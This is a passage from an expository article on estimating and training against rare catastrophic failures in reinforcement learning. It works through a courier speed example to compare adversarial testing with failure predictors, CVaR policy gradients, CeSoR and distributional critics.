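| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

An estimate counted as successful if it was within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. That is accurate enough to get the sign of the courier's Q(fast) right, since estimated crash rates from one in 30,000 to three in 10,000 give values from −2.3 to −29.

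A random test as long as the humanoid's entire training, which was under 300,000 episodes, had less than a 95% chance of revealing a single fall. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid by random testing, 36 never fell, so the results could not be used to rank those 36. Testing with the predictor identified a version over three times as reliable as the one random testing selected.

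The method relies on later agents failing in similar ways to earlier ones. If training removes the familiar failures and creates new ones, the predictor may direct tests away from the new failures. The estimate will then often be too low when the number of tests is limited.

Later methods also control what happens during a run. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the environment as an opponent that learns to cause the rare event, and reports needing orders of magnitude fewer samples than other methods. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a learned sampling distribution that depends on the current state.

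### Learning from the worst outcomes

A designer can also train the agent on a different objective. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst share α of outcomes. For fast drives with α = 1%, that share includes all the crashes, which make up 1% of it, so

CVaR(fast) = 1 − 0.01 × 100,000 = −999

Slow drives have a CVaR of 0, so the gap in CVaR between fast and slow drives is far larger than the difference of 9 in their averages. But a CVaR estimated from recorded drives doesn't reflect crashes that never occurred in them. If 1,000 fast drives include no crash, even the worst 1% earn 1, so a courier who maximised CVaR would drive fast too.

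Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a policy gradient for this objective:

∇CVaR = E[ (G − q) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ], averaged over runs with G ≤ q

where q is the α-quantile, the return that separates the worst share α from the rest. In this formula q takes the place of the baseline, but other constants won't do, because ∇log π generally does not average to zero over the worst runs alone.

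They tried the method on the video game Tetris, with extra points for clearing several lines at once. Compared with an ordinary policy gradient, the agent scored lower on average but higher in its worst 5% of games. It avoided building deep gaps, which can earn many points but make it easier to lose. With α = 1% and 200 games per update, importance sampling made learning more than twice as fast.

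*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) identifies a failure called blindness to success. In the paper's maze, an agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. The short path passes through a zone where a guard is present one time in five and, when present, takes an average of 32 points. The short path has a better average return, but the long path does better in the worst 5% of runs.

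The CVaR policy gradient never learned the long path. During training, the agent took it in up to half of the runs, but none of those runs was among the worst 5%. Soon, in almost all of the worst runs, the agent wandered without reaching the goal or the guard and got a return of −32. The quantile q was then also −32, so G − q was zero and learning stopped. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if an agent trains on 400 runs per update and a quarter of its runs tie for the lowest return, its chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

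CeSoR starts training on all runs and gradually narrows to the worst 5%, so that the agent can learn from successes. It also makes the simulator produce more guards and higher payments, so that the short path looks as risky as it is in bad conditions. Without the extra guards, the agent learned to take the short path, and without the gradual narrowing, it still didn't learn from successes.

They also tested distributional critics, which predict the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average:

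| Method | Objective | Average return | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Average | 4 | −63 |
| Distributional critic | Average | 3 | −73 |
| CVaR policy gradient | Worst 5% | −32 | −32 |
| Distributional critic | Worst 5% | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | Worst 5% | 2 | −7 |

So a distributional critic did not remove the blindness. In a second task, allocating servers to handle user requests, CeSoR cut the cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 44% compared with the ordinary policy gradient and raised the average cost by only 7%. However, CeSoR requires some control over the training conditions, and the rare event in that task, a sudden peak in demand, was common enough to occur about once in 72 episodes.

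Many distributional critics can also miss very rare events because they predict a fixed number of evenly spaced quantiles. With 200 quantiles, the lowest is at 0.25%, far above the courier's crash rate of 0.01%, so all 200 predictions, and their average, would settle at 1 even with unlimited data. The critic would need more than 5,000 quantiles for the lowest one to reflect the crash.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) combines the CVaR gradient with a critic that predicts quantiles. CVaR is hard to learn step by step because the rewards already collected affect whether a run ends among the worst. Quantiles can be learned step by step, which lets the method learn from successful runs too. In a maze with a very noisy reward on the short path, the plain CVaR method failed to learn a reasonable policy from 20 runs per update, while the combined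 method quickly and reliably learned the long path. The paper does not establish whether the quantile updates always converge.

When extreme losses are scarce, statisticians often fit a curve to the moderately large ones and extrapolate. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, build this method into a CVaR policy gradient and test it on protecting a financial position against rare market movements. This method would not help the courier, whose record has no moderate losses to extrapolate from. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the agent so that its worst results on many tasks can be forecast accurately from its results on a few.

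### Can an agent learn the expected return?

Even if −9 is the right score for driving fast, there is good reason to doubt that an agent could ever learn it from its own ordinary experience alone. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show that its car is safe enough, the company would have to test it for at least 100 million miles.

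Agents can also use other information, such as a simulator, a known accident rate, the failures of weaker agents or near misses. Suppose one fast drive in 100 leads to a skid and one skid in 100 leads to a crash. If the courier already knows from other driving how often skids end in crashes, a critic can value each skid at −1,000. A record of 1,000 fast drives will contain about ten skids, which is enough to show that driving fast is a mistake, provided the critic can recognise a skid. This is a benefit of bootstrapping. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) finds that bootstrapping can estimate rare-event quantities far more efficiently than averaging complete runs.

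Caution is less useful without such information. After 1,000 fast drives without a crash, a crash rate of up to 0.3% is still plausible, so a cautious courier might assume an average loss of 300 per drive. But 1,000 slow drives without a crash would justify the same assumption about driving slowly. To tell which speed is dangerous, the courier has to know something about what causes crashes.

### Is the expected return the right standard?

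Now suppose everyone knows that only one fast drive in a million ends in a crash. Then Q(fast) = 1 − 0.1 = +0.9, and the courier should drive fast. A critic of this standard might answer that saving a little time does not justify any avoidable risk of disaster. More data cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what the agent should aim for.

A defender of expected return can reply that the penalty is too small. If a crash is worse than a loss of 100,000, the designer should set a larger penalty, and above a million the expected return favours driving slowly. This approach depends entirely on choosing the right number, and a trainer who standardises each batch may then remove the larger penalty's effect.

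The alternative is to change the objective. With α = 1%, the CVaR of a fast drive is 1 − 0.0001 × 100,000 = −9, so a courier who maximised CVaR would drive slowly. A designer can still take the average into account. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) optimises a combination of the average and CVaR, and *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) treats CVaR as a constraint.

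But the choice CVaR favours depends on what counts as one outcome. A million fast drives save time worth a million and cause one crash on average. If all million drives count as a single outcome, the worst 1% of outcomes average about 4.4 crashes and still come out about 560,000 ahead, so CVaR now favours driving fast. Expected returns add up, so they favour the same choice for one drive as for a million.
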